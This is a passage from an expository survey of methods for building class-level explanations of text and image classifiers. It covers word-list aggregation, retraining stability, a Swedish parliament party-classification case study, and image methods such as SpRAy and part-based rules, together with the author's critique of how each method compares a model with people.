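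Shi and colleagues use a simpler correction. They divide a word's total attention weight in a class by its frequency in the training corpus plus a constant. Attention weights are numbers inside the model for how much each word contributes to the model's representation of the text. Applying the same idea to the counts above, with a constant of 10 and no occurrences in other classes, gives 0.007 for "the", 0.60 for "refund" and 0.09 for the surname. Adding the constant is enough to fix both problems here, but someone still has to choose its size.

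### What happens on real data

Mor and colleagues tried the scores on tweets about either the coronavirus or a documentary, and on Amazon reviews of toys and household goods that a model classified as spam or non-spam. The resulting lists largely fit the example. For household reviews in the spam class, the probabilistic score gave "great", "love" and "best". The average gave "castle", "kumar" and "farewell", and the square-root score mixed "great" and "love" with "and", "my" and "I". For positive tweets about the coronavirus, the square-root score ranked "corona" among the top twenty words, while the probabilistic score ranked it around 750th.

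The two groups disagree about which score is best. Van der Linden and colleagues ranked words by their LIME scores and measured how far the model's confidence fell when they deleted the highest-ranked words. The square-root score did barely better than a random order. The average did best on 3,000 short reviews with two classes, and the entropy-weighted score did best on newsgroup posts with twenty classes. But in Mor and colleagues' experiments, the average did worst and the other scores were about equal.

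Much of this is probably due to a difference in the tests. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words that each text contained, so a rare word counted whenever it appeared. Mor and colleagues deleted only the top twenty words overall, and most texts contain neither "castle" nor "kumar". Mor and colleagues' test is better suited to a comparison with people, who will see a short list and not a ranking of the whole vocabulary.

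The probabilistic and square-root scores do almost equally well on this test, so Mor and colleagues use case studies to argue that the probabilistic score gives more useful lists. Their argument rests largely on how plausible the lists look. They may well be right for someone who wants to read the lists, but choosing the score whose words look most sensible also makes the model look more like people. A researcher comparing the model with people should choose a score before seeing the lists, or report the match under several scores.

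Computing time is another obstacle, because the local method has to run on every text. Applying the published anchor code to 10,000 documents took Mor and colleagues almost two days. They cut this to a little over an hour by optimising the code, then made the calculation up to 30 times faster again. Their program keeps a running list of the best words and skips any word that could not reach the list even if it were an anchor in every remaining text. It also tries 50 replacements for each hidden word instead of 500, and accepts less certainty about individual anchors because errors tend to even out over many texts. The faster versions generally share about 80% of their top words with the slower one. This is good enough for exploring a model, but when one word in five changes, a small difference in agreement with people doesn't mean much.

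### Filtering the list and reading words in context

Mor and colleagues also save time by leaving out common function words such as "the", which they regard as uninformative, and words that occur fewer than five times. Removing function words is risky because the model may rely on them. Before filtering, "not" and "but" were the top two words for toy reviews that the model classed as genuine. Deleting "not" hides a point of agreement if people reading a complaint also rely on it, as they probably do, and hides a difference if they don't. Listing function words separately is safer.

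The remaining words still have to be read in context. On the same list, "thought" looks neutral, but reviewers typically use it to express disappointment, as in "I thought it would be bigger". "Hand" is a top word for positive tweets about the coronavirus because it typically refers to hand sanitiser. When Mor and colleagues added the sentence "I bought hand sanitizers" to tweets with other labels, the model's accuracy fell by 44%, compared with 2% when they left out "hand". The word clearly influences the model, but few people would take a mention of hand sanitiser as a sign that a tweet is positive.

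Ribeiro and colleagues designed the square-root score to choose which texts to show in full. Their method, SP-LIME, selects a small set $V$ of texts whose explanations cover as many important words as possible. The coverage of a set is

$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some text in }V\text{ has word }j\text{ in its explanation}\bigr]\,I_j,$$

where $I_j$ is the word's square-root score. Finding the best set takes too long, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the text that raises coverage most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

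Suppose one message has "prize" and "winner" in its explanation, another has "prize" and "free", and a third has "password" and "verify". If every score is 1, "prize" has an importance of √2, about 1.41, and the other words have 1. Either prize message covers a total importance of 2.41 and the password message covers 2, so the algorithm starts with a prize message. The other prize message would then add only 1, because "prize" is already covered, so the algorithm picks the password message next. These two messages show a reader that the filter catches two different kinds of spam, which a pooled list would not show.

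In simulations, Ribeiro and colleagues found that this choice helped most when users saw only a few texts. They also asked people to pick the better of two classifiers from the explanations. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), 75% succeeded when the texts were chosen at random, and more succeeded when SP-LIME chose them. Van der Linden and colleagues object that doing better than random selection doesn't show that the selected texts represent the model as a whole.

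A list of words found in a class's posts can't show that a classifier also used the absence of certain words as evidence. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) extracted rules from a network that sorted newsgroup posts into medicine, space, electronics and cryptography. Single words were often enough to identify posts about space. One rule for electronics, however, required the word "used" and the absence of eight others, including "medication", whose absence helped to rule out medicine.

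### SACX and training the model a hundred times

The methods so far explain a single trained model. But training involves chance, because the model starts from partly random settings and sees the examples in a random order. Rönnqvist and colleagues developed the Stable Attribution Class Explanation method (SACX) to find which words stay on the list when the model is retrained.

They applied it to registers, which are kinds of text such as news reports or song lyrics. Their corpus has nearly 50,000 English web texts in eight registers, and they used 38,760 of them. The classifier was XLM-R, a language model that they fine-tuned for the task. Each of the 100 runs worked as follows:

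1. Shuffle the texts, train the classifier on two thirds of them and set the rest aside.
2. Classify the texts set aside and keep the correct labels to which the model gives a probability above 0.7.
3. Score the words with Integrated Gradients, and rescale the scores within each text. If the model splits a word into pieces, use the highest score of any piece.
4. Keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each text.

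After the last run, they ranked the words in each class by average score and kept those selected in more than 70% of the runs. They also removed words that occurred in fewer than five texts.

Most words appeared in only a few runs. Before filtering, the ten highest-scoring words for informational description included "lollies", "verdant" and "especially", with scores between 0.79 and 0.93, but none of the ten was selected in more than three runs. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th with a score of 0.56 and was selected in 98 runs. To collect 100 stable words for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

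No word passed the stability test for the spoken register. The classifiers were also bad at recognising this register. Their mean F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 26%, compared with 68% for the task as a whole, and the standard deviation was 23 points. Many of them had probably learned little about the class, so a stable list would have had little to describe.

For the other registers, the stable words mostly make sense. Interactive discussion has "question", "answer" and "forum", and how-to texts have "recipe" and "tutorial". But the list for opinion includes "monday", "tuesday", "wednesday" and "thursday", each selected in at least 97 runs, and the list for lyrics includes "lyricsmode", apparently the name of a website. Retraining filters out words that a single run picked up by chance, but every run learns from much the same texts, so a stable word can still be a spurious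 cue.

### Distinctiveness and coverage

Rönnqvist and colleagues also proposed ways to measure the quality of such lists. Intrinsic distinctiveness is the share of a class's words that appear on no other class's list, averaged over the classes:

$$\mathrm{Dist}_{\mathrm{int}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{|K_c\setminus K_{\neg c}|}{|K_c|},$$

where $C$ is the set of classes, $K_c$ the list for class $c$ and $K_{\neg c}$ the words on all the other lists. If the spam list is "prize", "password", "verify" and "free", and only "free" also appears on the list for ordinary mail, the spam list scores 0.75.

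Coverage is the share of a class's list that occurs in a typical text of the class. Extrinsic distinctiveness compares this with the share that occurs in texts outside the class, which they call cross-coverage:

$$\mathrm{Dist}_{\mathrm{ext}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}-\mathrm{XCov}}{\mathrm{Cov}}.$$

If the average spam message contains 25% of the spam list and the average ordinary message contains 5%, the result is 0.8.

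They compared SACX with two simpler methods, using 100 words per class. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that gives each word a weight, so the list can be read directly from the weights. The other was TF-IDF, which uses no classifier and gives high scores to words that are frequent in a text but rare in the corpus.

| Method | Intrinsic distinctiveness (%) | Extrinsic distinctiveness (%) | Coverage (%) |
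|---|---|---|---|
| SACX | 82.57 | 44.27 | 10.08 |
| Linear SVM | 91.43 | 39.94 | 10.53 |
| TF-IDF | 29.86 | 43.92 | 10.37 |

A typical text therefore contains about ten of the hundred SACX words for its own class, and five or six of those for another class. The SVM does better on two of the three measures, even though SACX has a slight advantage because its developers used the same measures to choose its settings.

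The TF-IDF results are the most instructive for comparing a model with people. TF-IDF doesn't use a classifier, yet it almost equals SACX on extrinsic distinctiveness and slightly beats it on coverage. The three measures show how well a list describes the texts in a class, so a list could score well on all of them without describing the classifier.

### Does a stable list describe one model or the way of training it?

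Rönnqvist and colleagues say they are explaining a classifier configuration, meaning the combination of language model, settings and training procedure. Anyone who checks a filter before using it has one particular model, which can differ from others trained with the same configuration. The researchers cite earlier work in which retrained copies of a language model did equally well on the test data but generalised very differently to a related task.

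Suppose 60 of 100 retrained filters rely on the archive stamp. A threshold of 70% removes the stamp from the list. If the filter in use is one of the 60, the stable list omits one of its main cues and makes the filter seem to decide more like people than it does. If 80 of the filters rely on the stamp instead, it stays on the list, even if the filter in use is one of the 20 that ignore it.

It is also hard to tell how much of the instability in SACX comes from the models, because each run explains a different third of the texts. A word that occurs in only one text is included in about a third of the runs, so it could not reach the 70% threshold even if all hundred models relied on it. A word that occurs in three texts has just under a 70% chance of being included in a run. SACX ranks words by their average score, which favours rare words, so thousands of rare words will come near the top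 and then fail the threshold. This probably explains part of the figure of 22,940, but it can't explain all of it, because "especially" is common and was still selected in only one run.

The comparison with the SVM has the same problem. The SVM's top hundred filtered words were selected in 92% of runs on average, against 74% for XLM-R's. But the SVM's words come from its weights for the whole vocabulary and don't depend on which texts are explained in a run.

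The remedy is to explain the same texts every time. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* does this to follow one model through training, so that any change in the explanation must come from the model. The same precaution would work for retraining, with one set of texts held out of training and explained in every run.

Aggregation may itself reduce the instability. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that retraining an image classifier can change its heat maps for individual images, but statistics that compared models across many images were stable over several retrainings. This is encouraging, but it concerns image regions, and a vocabulary has many more features, most of them rare.

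The main word list used to check a particular model should come from that model. Retrained copies then help to interpret a mismatch with people. If "tuesday" appears in the lists of nearly all the copies, the cause is probably the data or the training procedure, and training the model again will not fix it. If the word appears only in the original model's list, another training run might fix the problem.

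### Separate lists for parts of a class

More recent work tries to avoid a single list for a whole class. In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model!*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system that detects chatbots posing as customers in conversations with a hotel or travel service, with AI and human as its two classes. The word lists also include phrases and are grouped by dialogue act, which is what the speaker is doing, such as stating where a hotel should be.

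The system first matches parts of each message to dialogue acts by similarity of meaning. It then scores the words with a variant of Shapley values and gives each phrase the average of its words' scores. It aggregates these scores into a separate list for each act and class, using either Mor and colleagues' probabilistic score or a statistic that identifies words more frequent in one body of text than in another. For a new message, the system combines the lists for the acts the message contains. When customers stated their travel needs, for example, "any options?" pointed to AI and "my wife" pointed to a human.

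Grouping helps with the pooling problem because a phrase can be typical of a chatbot in one situation and not in another. When Yuan and colleagues deleted the top twenty entries from the messages, the model's confidence fell further with the grouped lists than with a single list, on both datasets and for both classes. This may be partly because grouped lists contain more phrases that occur in the message. Yuan and colleagues explain the weaker results on human messages in a similar way, saying that people's wording varies so much that fewer of the listed words appear.

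They also showed each of thirteen people four examples. Participants preferred the system's explanation to a plain list of scores in 69% of the responses. That explanation was a full report with written sentences, so we can learn little from the result about the grouping itself. Such a preference is also evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) makes word scores more specific to a class. It gives a language model the text and the names of all the classes, hides random words, and records how the probability of the correct class changes. Naming the classes is meant to bring out words that distinguish easily confused classes. People compared with the model would then need the same instructions, because someone who has to distinguish spam from newsletters will mark different words from someone who only has to say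 why a message is spam.

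## A worked case with speeches from the Swedish parliament

Saynova and colleagues did most of the check on one task. Their classifier predicts whether a speech in the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, came from the Moderates or the Social Democrats, the main parties of the right and the left. The researchers also had two people attempt the task, extracted a word list for each party from the classifier, and compared the lists with what political scientists know about the parties.

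### Two models and two annotators

The speeches date from 1993 to 2018, with 104,842 by Social Democrats and 62,160 by Moderates. Politicians often name their opponents, which would make the task trivial, so the researchers automatically blanked party names and words for people of a particular political persuasion. They accepted that some references would remain. They also dropped speeches of fewer than 50 words, which are mostly procedural, and balanced the two parties. This left 108,169 speeches for training, 12,019 for testing and 2,000 for validation. They used the validation speeches for the explanations.

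The classifier was a Swedish version of the language model BERT, fine-tuned for the task. It labelled 78.44% of the test speeches correctly. Logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, reached 76.94%, and adding phrases of two and three words did not improve it. Most of the usable evidence therefore seems to lie in single words, which suits a method that produces lists of single words.

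The most predictive words in the logistic regression included political ones, such as "sick", "unemployed" and a Moderate Party catchphrase about employment, but also "the", "also" and "in particular".

The two annotators labelled 100 speeches and got 58 and 56 right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 58 right about 7% of the time and at least 56 right about 14% of the time, so neither score is distinguishable from chance. If the 100 speeches had the same mix of parties as the whole collection, answering "Social Democrat" every time would have scored about 63%. A study would need around 400 speeches to have a good chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 57% from guessing.

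The annotators agreed more than their scores suggest. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.4. If both used the two labels about equally often, they would agree on about 50 speeches by chance, so a kappa of 0.4 means they agreed on about 70. Given their scores, they must both have been right on about 42 of these and both wrong on about 28. The task is hard, and Saynova and colleagues take the kappa as a sign of this. The kappa also suggests that the annotators shared some idea of how each party talks, and that it often misled them.

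### From single speeches to two lists

The method has four steps:

1. Run LIME on the speeches that the classifier labels correctly and keep the ten highest-scoring words in each.
2. Use the sign of each score to put the word on one party's list or the other's.
3. Sort each list so that informative words come first.
4. Show the top words in the passages where they occur.

In *Text Representations and Explainability for Political Science Applications* (Saynova, 2023), LIME makes 5,000 altered copies of each speech. When it deletes a word, it deletes every occurrence, so each word gets one score per speech, even if BERT treats it differently in different sentences.

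In the second step, a word that shifts the classifier's prediction for a Moderate's speech towards the Social Democrats goes on the Social Democrats' list. A word can appear on both lists if its effect depends on the context. The Moderates' list had 2,043 words and the Social Democrats' had 2,085. After the researchers removed words that occurred in only one or two speeches, 1,456 and 1,334 remained. These are still too many to read, so the third step largely determines what a reader learns about the classifier.

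Sorting is meant to separate content words from stop words. Content words, such as nouns and verbs, mean something on their own. Stop words are very common and reveal little about the topic. They are mostly function words like "the", but in the Riksdag they also include procedural words like "talman" (the speaker of the parliament). Saynova and colleagues tried two ways of sorting.

One divides a word's total LIME score by the number of times it occurs:

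$$h_j=\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_{ij},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the score of word $j$ in speech $i$, $N$ is the number of speeches and $m_j$ is how often the word occurs in them. Like the average score of van der Linden and colleagues, this ranks a rare word with high scores above a common word with low ones, even if the common word has the higher total. The score is good at finding words that matter when they occur, but a word at the bottom of the list may still have a large influence on the classifier overall.

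The other way of sorting uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the words on a party's list differ most, and each word's score is its position along that direction:

$$h(w)=u\cdot(e_w-\bar e),$$

where $e_w$ is the word's embedding, $\bar e$ the average embedding on the list and $u$ the direction. With only two numbers per word, "tax" might be (3, 1), "budget" (2, 1), "together" (−2, −1) and "lady" (−3, −1). The direction then runs from "lady" to "tax", and the scores are about 3.2, 2.2, −2.2 and −3.2.

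Saynova and colleagues used embeddings from general Swedish text and found that this direction separates political words from everyday ones. They suggest that general text uses political terms in distinctive contexts, which places the terms' embeddings close together. But the classifier doesn't affect this ordering once the lists exist, so the top word is the most political of the words that LIME picked out, not necessarily the one that influenced the classifier most.

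### What the lists contain

These are the words at the two ends of each list, in translation. Each entry, such as "tax cuts", is a single word in Swedish.

| Party | Sorting | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | LIME score per occurrence | left-wing government, poverty alleviation, benefits dependency, of peace, able to work | as, one (two forms) |
| Moderates | PCA | expenditure area, the budget bill, employment tax credit, unemployment insurance, tax increases | high quality, beautiful, classic |
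| Social Democrats | LIME score per occurrence | the deliberation, Moderate-led, KD (the Christian Democrats), the tax cuts, the bourgeois (parties) | have, of, for |
| Social Democrats | PCA | the budget bill, labour market policy, a name for the Moderates, youth unemployment, tax cuts | together, "u", lady |

Both sorting methods clearly move general words to the bottom. Saynova and colleagues say the top words all relate to taxes and employment, the main subjects of left–right conflict in Sweden. That description fits the PCA lists better than the other lists, which include "of peace" and "the deliberation".

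Several top words for the Social Democrats are references to opponents that the blanking missed. A human reader would also guess that someone attacking a "Moderate-led" government is a Social Democrat, so the classifier probably does agree with people here, though only on a trivial cue that the blanking was supposed to remove. These words may also reflect who was in government. The Social Democrats governed for about sixteen of the years covered, and the Moderates led the government from 2006 to 2014. Training a classifier on speeches from one government's term and testing it on another's would show how much it relies on the language of government and opposition.

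"Tax cuts" is near the top of both lists for the Social Democrats, and "tax increases" is near the top of one list for the Moderates, apparently because each party often mentions the policy it opposes. Someone who sees "tax cuts" and guesses "Moderate" would be using the same word as the classifier to reach the opposite label. Counting only shared words would record this as agreement, so the comparison also needs to record which party each word points to.

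Lists like these reflect both which topics a party talks about and how it talks about them. For example, "unemployment insurance" could be on the Moderates' list just because they gave more speeches about it. Evkoski and Pollak (2023), in *XAI in Computational Linguistics*, reduced this problem by using only speeches about migrants in the Slovenian parliament. Their explanations linked left-leaning speakers with "people", "unity" and "refugees", and right-leaning speakers with "nationality" and "illegal migrants". When all the speeches are about the same topic, differences in vocabulary are more likely to reflect how the speakers see the issue.

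For comparison, Saynova and colleagues used SP-LIME to select 20 representative speeches for the same classifier, 9 by Social Democrats and 11 by Moderates. The explanation of the first speech consisted of "is", "the", "as", "we", "to", "you" and similar words, plus "NATO membership" and "the coalition government". Some later explanations were more recognisable. The twelfth included "middle income earner", "deregulations" and "the housing market", and the sixteenth included "long-term unemployed" and "sick". SP-LIME favours words that cover many speeches, and they conclude that it overemphasises stop words.

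### Face validity and construct validity

Saynova and colleagues checked the lists in two ways common in the social sciences. One was for face validity, which a measure has if it looks as if it measures what it should. The top words mostly pass, since one expects the two parties to argue about taxes and jobs. They acknowledge that this judgment depends on implicit decisions that vary between researchers. Few people would have been surprised to see "poverty alleviation" on either party's list. A stricter check would be to show readers the top words without the party names and ask them to sort the words by party.

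Construct validity is the degree to which results support conclusions about what one wants to measure, here whether a speech is typical of its party. Saynova and colleagues assessed it by looking at the 20 words on either side of a top word. They give two passages for "labour market policy", from the Social Democrats' list. In one, the speaker calls for a good business climate, a new labour market policy and more training. In the other, the speaker says that some people need special support, which requires a good labour market policy. The researchers consider such demands typical of the Social Democrats.

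This evidence is weak, because a Moderate could easily have said much of this, especially the part about the business climate. The researchers would need to compare these passages with Moderate passages containing the same word, and ideally have someone judge them without knowing who spoke. Even then, the check would show only that the word is typical of the party, and the classifier might still hardly use it.

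### Accuracy by type of explanation

Saynova and colleagues also tested whether the classifier is more accurate when its explanation consists of political words. For each validation speech, including those the classifier got wrong, they added up the PCA scores of the ten words in the explanation. A positive sum means content words dominate.

| Explanation | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
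| Content words dominate | 186 | 25 | 88.15% |
| Common words dominate | 1,413 | 376 | 78.98% |

The gap is 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 14, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it shows only a correlation, because the two groups contain different speeches. A speech about tax policy probably gives any classifier more useful information than one that thanks a minister for an answer. In the speech of thanks, the classifier may rely on common words because there is little else, and it might do even worse without them.

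One could start by running the logistic regression on the same two groups. If it also does better on the 211 speeches, those speeches are probably just easier to classify. A more direct test would be to take speeches that contain both types of words, delete one type at a time, and measure how much accuracy falls.

The same figures cast doubt on the complaint about SP-LIME. Common words dominate the explanations of 1,789 of the 2,000 speeches (89%), so SP-LIME's first example, with its "is" and "the", may be closer to how the classifier usually works than a list that starts with "employment tax credit". Sorting makes the lists more useful to a political scientist but less suitable for comparing the classifier with people, because it puts the words that people would probably choose at the top and hides most of the others.

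### What the human side leaves open

Even at the top of its margin of error, the better annotator's score is only about 68%, well below BERT's 78%. The classifier must therefore use information in the speeches that the annotators missed, either in words they ignored or in words they misread. However, there were only two annotators, and BERT was trained on over 100,000 labelled speeches. A political journalist might score much higher than the annotators did.

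The study recorded the annotators' labels but not their reasons, so it is harder to say which evidence they used. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the annotators did poorly because they mainly looked for clues about policy, which is plausible but a guess. In her thesis, Saynova gives the example of a person who recognises a text as right-leaning because it calls for lower taxes, while a model relies on small differences in the use of "the" and "and". That example is also an assumption about how people read. The study's account of how people decide is therefore based on the researchers' own idea of which words are meaningful.

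Existing labels could provide a rough test. If people rely on policy, they should do better on speeches whose explanations consist mainly of content words. But only about one in ten validation speeches are like this, so a random sample of a hundred would contain ten or eleven. A better study would include more of these speeches and ask annotators to highlight words as they label, before seeing the classifier's lists.

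### Party style or a few frequent speakers

Stop words may be genuine cues to party, since members of different parties may really speak differently. They may instead reflect traits such as the members' age or gender. Miok (2022) cites research by Dahllöf, who found that the wording of Swedish political speeches partly predicts the speaker's age, gender and ideology. If one party has more older speakers, a classifier could learn to guess the party from the way older people talk.

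Saynova and colleagues are also concerned that a few very active speakers may have shaped the patterns. Party averages can't show whether this happened. Suppose Social Democrats average 12 uses of "also" per thousand words and Moderates average 10. The Social Democrats' average could be 12 because every member uses the word at that rate, or because one member gives a tenth of the party's speeches and uses it 30 times, while the rest use it 10 times like the Moderates. The word is a feature of how the party speaks only in the first case.

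Three checks would help to tell these cases apart:

- Calculate each speaker's rate separately and compare the parties with every speaker counted once.
- Train the classifier again without the most active speakers and see whether the same stop words come up.
- Put all of a speaker's speeches in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier has to label people it has never encountered.

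If accuracy stays near 78% on speakers who weren't in the training data, personal habits can't explain much of it. A large fall would mean that the classifier had partly learned to recognise individuals. The paper doesn't mention keeping training and test speakers separate, so recognising individuals may account for some of its test accuracy.

### The missing test of faithfulness

Saynova and colleagues left for future work the question of whether the lists are faithful to BERT. The lists are based partly on interventions, because LIME deletes words and measures how BERT's output changes. But LIME does this for only one speech at a time, and the sorting then changes what a reader sees. In her 2023 thesis, Saynova named causal methods as a next step.

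Her doctoral thesis, *Fact and Ideology in the Machine* (2025), presents the method as a way to assess whether people and models make decisions alike. Its summary of the study repeats the earlier results and reports no test of faithfulness. The thesis also describes experiments that change the internal states of language models and measure the effect on their output, but these concern how the models recall facts. A simple first test for the party classifier would be to delete the words at the top of the lists from new speeches, then delete the stop words instead, and compare how many labels change.

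## Finding the image parts and concepts that mark a class

The word "prize" is the same word in every message, so a researcher can average its scores over a thousand messages. Pixels don't correspond in this way, because the pixel in row 50 and column 80 might show a zebra's ear in one photograph and grass in the next. Suppose a classifier recognises two zebras by their stripes, but one stands on the left of its photograph and the other on the right. The average of the two heat maps has moderate scores on both sides and doesn't show that stripes were the cue. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) point out in *MorphoSHAP* that superpixels, small patches of similar pixels, don't correspond from image to image either.

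Adding up attributions across images requires units that mean the same thing in every image. The choice of units limits what a comparison with people can find. If the units are ears, legs and stripes, the explanation can't include a caption in the corner, even if the classifier relies only on that caption.

### Synthesising an image of the class

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2014), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, avoided the problem by not explaining photographs at all. They searched for the image that gets the highest score for a class:

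$$I^*=\arg\max_I\; S_c(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the network's score for class $c$, and the second term penalises extreme pixel values, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. The search has four steps:

1. Start from a blank image.
2. Calculate how the class score changes with each pixel.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score minus the penalty.
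4. Repeat until the result stops improving.

This is much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score of the class rather than its probability, because the probability of "zebra" also rises when the scores of other classes fall. A search that maximized the probability might therefore make the image less like a horse instead of more like a zebra.

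Suppose an image has two pixels, the score is $2x_1-x_2$ and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The best image is (2, −1), with a bright first pixel and a moderately dark second one. For a linear classifier like this, the synthesised image reproduces the weights. For a deep network, the search finds one of many high-scoring images, and a different starting point or penalty can lead to another.

The result resembles the classification images that reverse correlation produces for people, and neither method requires choosing features in advance. But reverse correlation measures responses to small changes in a neutral stimulus, while this search can produce images very different from any real photograph. Those images can mislead people about how the network responds to real photographs.

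Someone also has to interpret the image, which is sometimes easy. When Google engineers used a network to synthesise images of dumbbells in 2015, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached, probably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without an arm. People don't need an arm to recognise a dumbbell, so the arm looks like a spurious cue. But the images don't show how often the network relies on the arm, or whether it would correctly label a dumbbell on a floor.

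### Clustering the heat maps of a class

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, kept the heat maps but sorted them into groups before summarising them. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the posture of its questioner. Their method is SpRAy, the clustering method mentioned earlier as a remedy for averages that mix two cues. It works as follows:

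1. Make a heat map for every image of the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the model and divides it among the inputs at each layer.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Work out from the links how many groups there are, and assign each map to one.
5. Look at the images in each group.

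The fourth step uses a matrix built from the links,

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ is the number of separate groups. For example, three of six heat maps might be bright in the centre and three in the bottom left corner. If each map has links to the other two in its group, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so there are two groups. Real groups have some links between them, so the lowest eigenvalues are only close to zero, and researchers look for the first large gap.

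The best-known result concerns how an older type of classifier, not a deep network, recognised horses after training on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection. SpRAy found four groups among the heat maps for "horse". In one group the classifier relied on horses and their riders, in another on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding, and in the remaining two on a photographer's tag at the edge of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. When the researchers removed it from a photograph, the classifier no longer found a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

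Test accuracy had not revealed the problem, because many of the test photographs came from the same source and had the same tag. An average heat map might also have hidden it, since a cue in a fifth of the images leaves only a faint patch. The experiment with the car makes the result more convincing than a heat map alone, because it showed the effect of changing the suspected cue.

The tag formed two groups because it lies in different places in portrait and landscape photographs after they are shrunk to the same shape. SpRAy therefore seems to group cues partly by position. It works well for finding a tag that is always at the edge, but it might scatter a cue that moves around, such as a horse's ear, over many groups. SpRAy does not need a list of concepts chosen in advance, so it could find a tag that nobody had thought to look for. A person still has to look at each group and decide what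 its members have in common.

### Object parts and a greedy search for rules

A human account of a bird is likely to mention its beak and wings, so an explanation in terms of parts is easy to compare with it. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, let users choose the parts. Their vocabulary for birds was head, wings, tail, beak, eye, foot, chest and background. The method has five steps:

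1. Label the parts in some of the images. For their bird and car datasets, Rathore and Tadepalli used a random 15% of each class.
2. Divide every other image into superpixels, find a labelled image that looks similar, and copy its part labels by matching features from inside a neural network.
3. Search for minimal sets of superpixels that are enough for the class. With everything else blurred, a set must keep the score above 90% of its original value, and no smaller part of it may do so.
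4. Replace the superpixels in each set with the names of their parts.
5. Combine the sets from all the images into a short list of rules.

The sets resemble anchors, but they must preserve the score instead of the label. One image can have several such sets. For example, a bird's head and wing might be enough to preserve the score, and so might its tail.

The last step uses a greedy search. If $U$ contains the images that no rule covers yet and $R(S)$ the images for which the set of parts $S$ is sufficient, the algorithm adds the rule

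$$S^*=\arg\max_S\,|R(S)\cap U|,$$

removes the images it covers from $U$, and repeats. Suppose there are six photographs. "Head and wing" is sufficient in photographs 1 to 4, "beak" in 3 to 5, and "tail" in 5 and 6. The algorithm starts with "head and wing", which leaves photographs 5 and 6. "Tail" covers both and "beak" covers only one, so the algorithm adds "tail" and stops.

"Beak" is sufficient in half of the photographs but doesn't appear in the resulting list. If people recognise this bird by its beak, the list makes the classifier look less like them than it is. A short list is easier to read, but the comparison should use all the sufficient sets, or at least check the parts that people name before concluding that the classifier doesn't use those parts.

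Copying the labels also introduces errors. Rathore and Tadepalli tested this step on 158 classes whose true parts were known, and on average 84.28% of superpixels got the right label. Among the six classes they report separately, accuracy ranged from 84.10% for walker hounds to 95.04% for sports cars. If errors were independent and each part in a rule were labeled from one superpixel, a three-part rule would have all its labels right about 60% of the time.

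They tested the rules on the 30% of images held out of the search and charted the share each rule covers. They also tried rules about the arrangement of parts, such as "head above body". Such a rule can cover more images than a list of parts because it may apply to both "head and body" and "head, body and tail". However, they removed all relations involving the background from these rules, saying that such relations gave no meaningful insight, and coverage fell. This is a bad choice for a comparison with people, because the rules would omit the most revealing cue used by a classifier that recognises an albatross by the sea behind it.

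Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that the same rule can hold for several classes. "Head and wing" might be sufficient to classify one photograph as an albatross and another as a kite, because the name "wing" leaves out the details that distinguish the two birds. The classifier and people can therefore use the same part but different details of it. For example, people may look at the wing's shape while the classifier uses its colour.

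### Combinations of objects as logical formulas

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, apply a similar search to images whose objects or parts already have labels. A set of objects now has to keep 95% of the class score. Their formula for "bedroom", limited to combinations that cover at least 3% of the images, is

$$\begin{aligned}\Phi={}&(\text{bed})_{26\%}\vee(\text{wall}\wedge\text{bed})_{25\%}\vee(\text{wall}\wedge\text{background})_{7\%}\\&\vee(\text{wall}\wedge\text{sofa})_{5\%}\vee(\text{wall})_{4\%}\vee(\text{wall}\wedge\text{floor}\wedge\text{bed})_{3\%},\end{aligned}$$

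where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In ordinary logic, "bed" would make "wall and bed" redundant. Here both stay, because the bed alone was enough in some photographs while others needed the wall as well.

People would probably agree that a bed marks a bedroom. They would hardly recognise a bedroom by its wall, yet the wall was sufficient for the classifier in 4% of the images. The classifier may have learned something about bedroom walls, such as their colour. But blurring doesn't remove the other objects completely, so the outline of a bed may also have helped. Vasu and colleagues plan to paint objects out instead, since blurred images also differ from anything in the training data.

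For "street" and "bedroom", 20 combinations covered about 85% of the validation images. But a formula can cover many images of a class without distinguishing it from other classes. In an illustration in the paper, "wall and floor" covers 35% of living rooms and 32% of dining rooms. Vasu and colleagues therefore also build an ordered list of rules for all the classes, in which each image gets the class of the first rule that applies. At each step, the algorithm adds the rule that makes the fewest mistakes, breaking ties by choosing the one that covers the most new images.

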